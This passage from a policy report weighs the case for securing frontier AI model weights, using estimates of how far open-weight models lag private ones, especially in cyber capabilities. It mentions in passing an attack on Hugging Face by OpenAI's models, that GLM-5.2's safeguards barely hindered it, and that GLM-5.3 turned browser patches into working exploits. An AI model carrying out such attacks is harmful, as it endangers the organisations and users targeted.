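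RAND doesn't say which methods companies should protect. Publishing them can help science and safety research, and others may soon discover them anyway. Secrecy also makes outside oversight harder, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence show.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Some developers publish the weights of models that are nearly as capable as the best private ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the gap for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, using an index that combines scores from many tests. The average gap was six months if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly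 higher than the earlier model's. Epoch had previously found an average of three months, using data from January 2023 to October 2025.

The true gap is probably larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. The index also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best private ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and on attacks against simulated company networks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best private models from four months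 earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

The networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. But the model's safeguards barely hindered it, and AISI made no special effort to maximise its performance. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the best private US models.

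The most recent cyber estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October, put the lag at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model by then was GLM-5.3, for which Zhipu had been collecting answers about hacking. Nobody has shown how much of its score came from distillation. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their estimates don't show that the lag has grown since July.

### How much time weight security buys

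These figures can be used to argue against expensive weight security. Protecting weights against states would take years of work and slow down research. If anyone can download a comparable model about half a year later, that work delays the spread of each model's capabilities by only a few months. The developer might do more good by spending the money on defences against misuse, which will be necessary in any case.

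The argument is weaker than it looks, because researchers measured the lag while the leading developers were guarding their weights. The measurements therefore don't show how short the lag would be without that security. If thieves could easily take a new model and post it online, the lag for that model might be a few days.

A thief can also take a model before its release. Suppose he copies it when training ends, three months before the public launch, and open-weight models catch up six months after the launch. Preventing the theft would delay his access to the model's capabilities by nine months. If the developer never releases the model, comparisons between public models can't show how much time the theft would save him.

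AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with the best private models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that open-weight models help defenders too. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's models. The article also quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

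A lead of a given length also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. In Anthropic's illustration, normal progress is a ninefold gain per year, so a six-month lead is worth a threefold gain. If progress were twice as fast, the same lead would be worth a ninefold gain.

Finally, the lag may not continue. It depends on a few companies choosing to publish their best models, and some have already held models back. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API, although both companies have published the weights of many other models. A company has good commercial reasons to keep a model that gives it a large advantage, and a government might stop it from publishing one that could help build weapons. But companies and governments may not show this restraint. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks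 of new models reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones.

### Where each argument applies

Expensive weight security is hardest to justify when open-weight models already have the same abilities. A thief who wants hacking skills would gain little from stealing Opus 4.5 now that he can download GLM-5.2. The developer may still want to protect a model like Opus 4.5 for commercial reasons, but the safety benefit is small.

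For the newest hacking skills, months can matter a great deal, because a flaw that defenders fix stays fixed on every machine that gets the update. How much they matter depends on how quickly people fix flaws and install updates. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them. Faster updates can help against an attack like this, but weight security can't, since anyone can download the model.

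The case is less clear for known biological weapons. New vaccines and better screening of orders for dangerous materials can take years, so a six-month delay may achieve little if an equally helpful open-weight model then appears. If companies withhold the weights of such models or filter their training data effectively, theft might be the main way for an amateur to get a model without safeguards, and weight security would be much more useful. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so the lag for biology could be quite different.

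The reply is most convincing for models that could design new weapons or automate AI research. Few companies would have reason to publish such models, and society may have no effective defence ready when a thief gets one. With a model that automates research, a thief's lead of a few months could keep growing. But the states most likely to steal such a model could also make good use of stolen research methods, so a developer that secured its weights but left its methods exposed might give them much of the same advantage.
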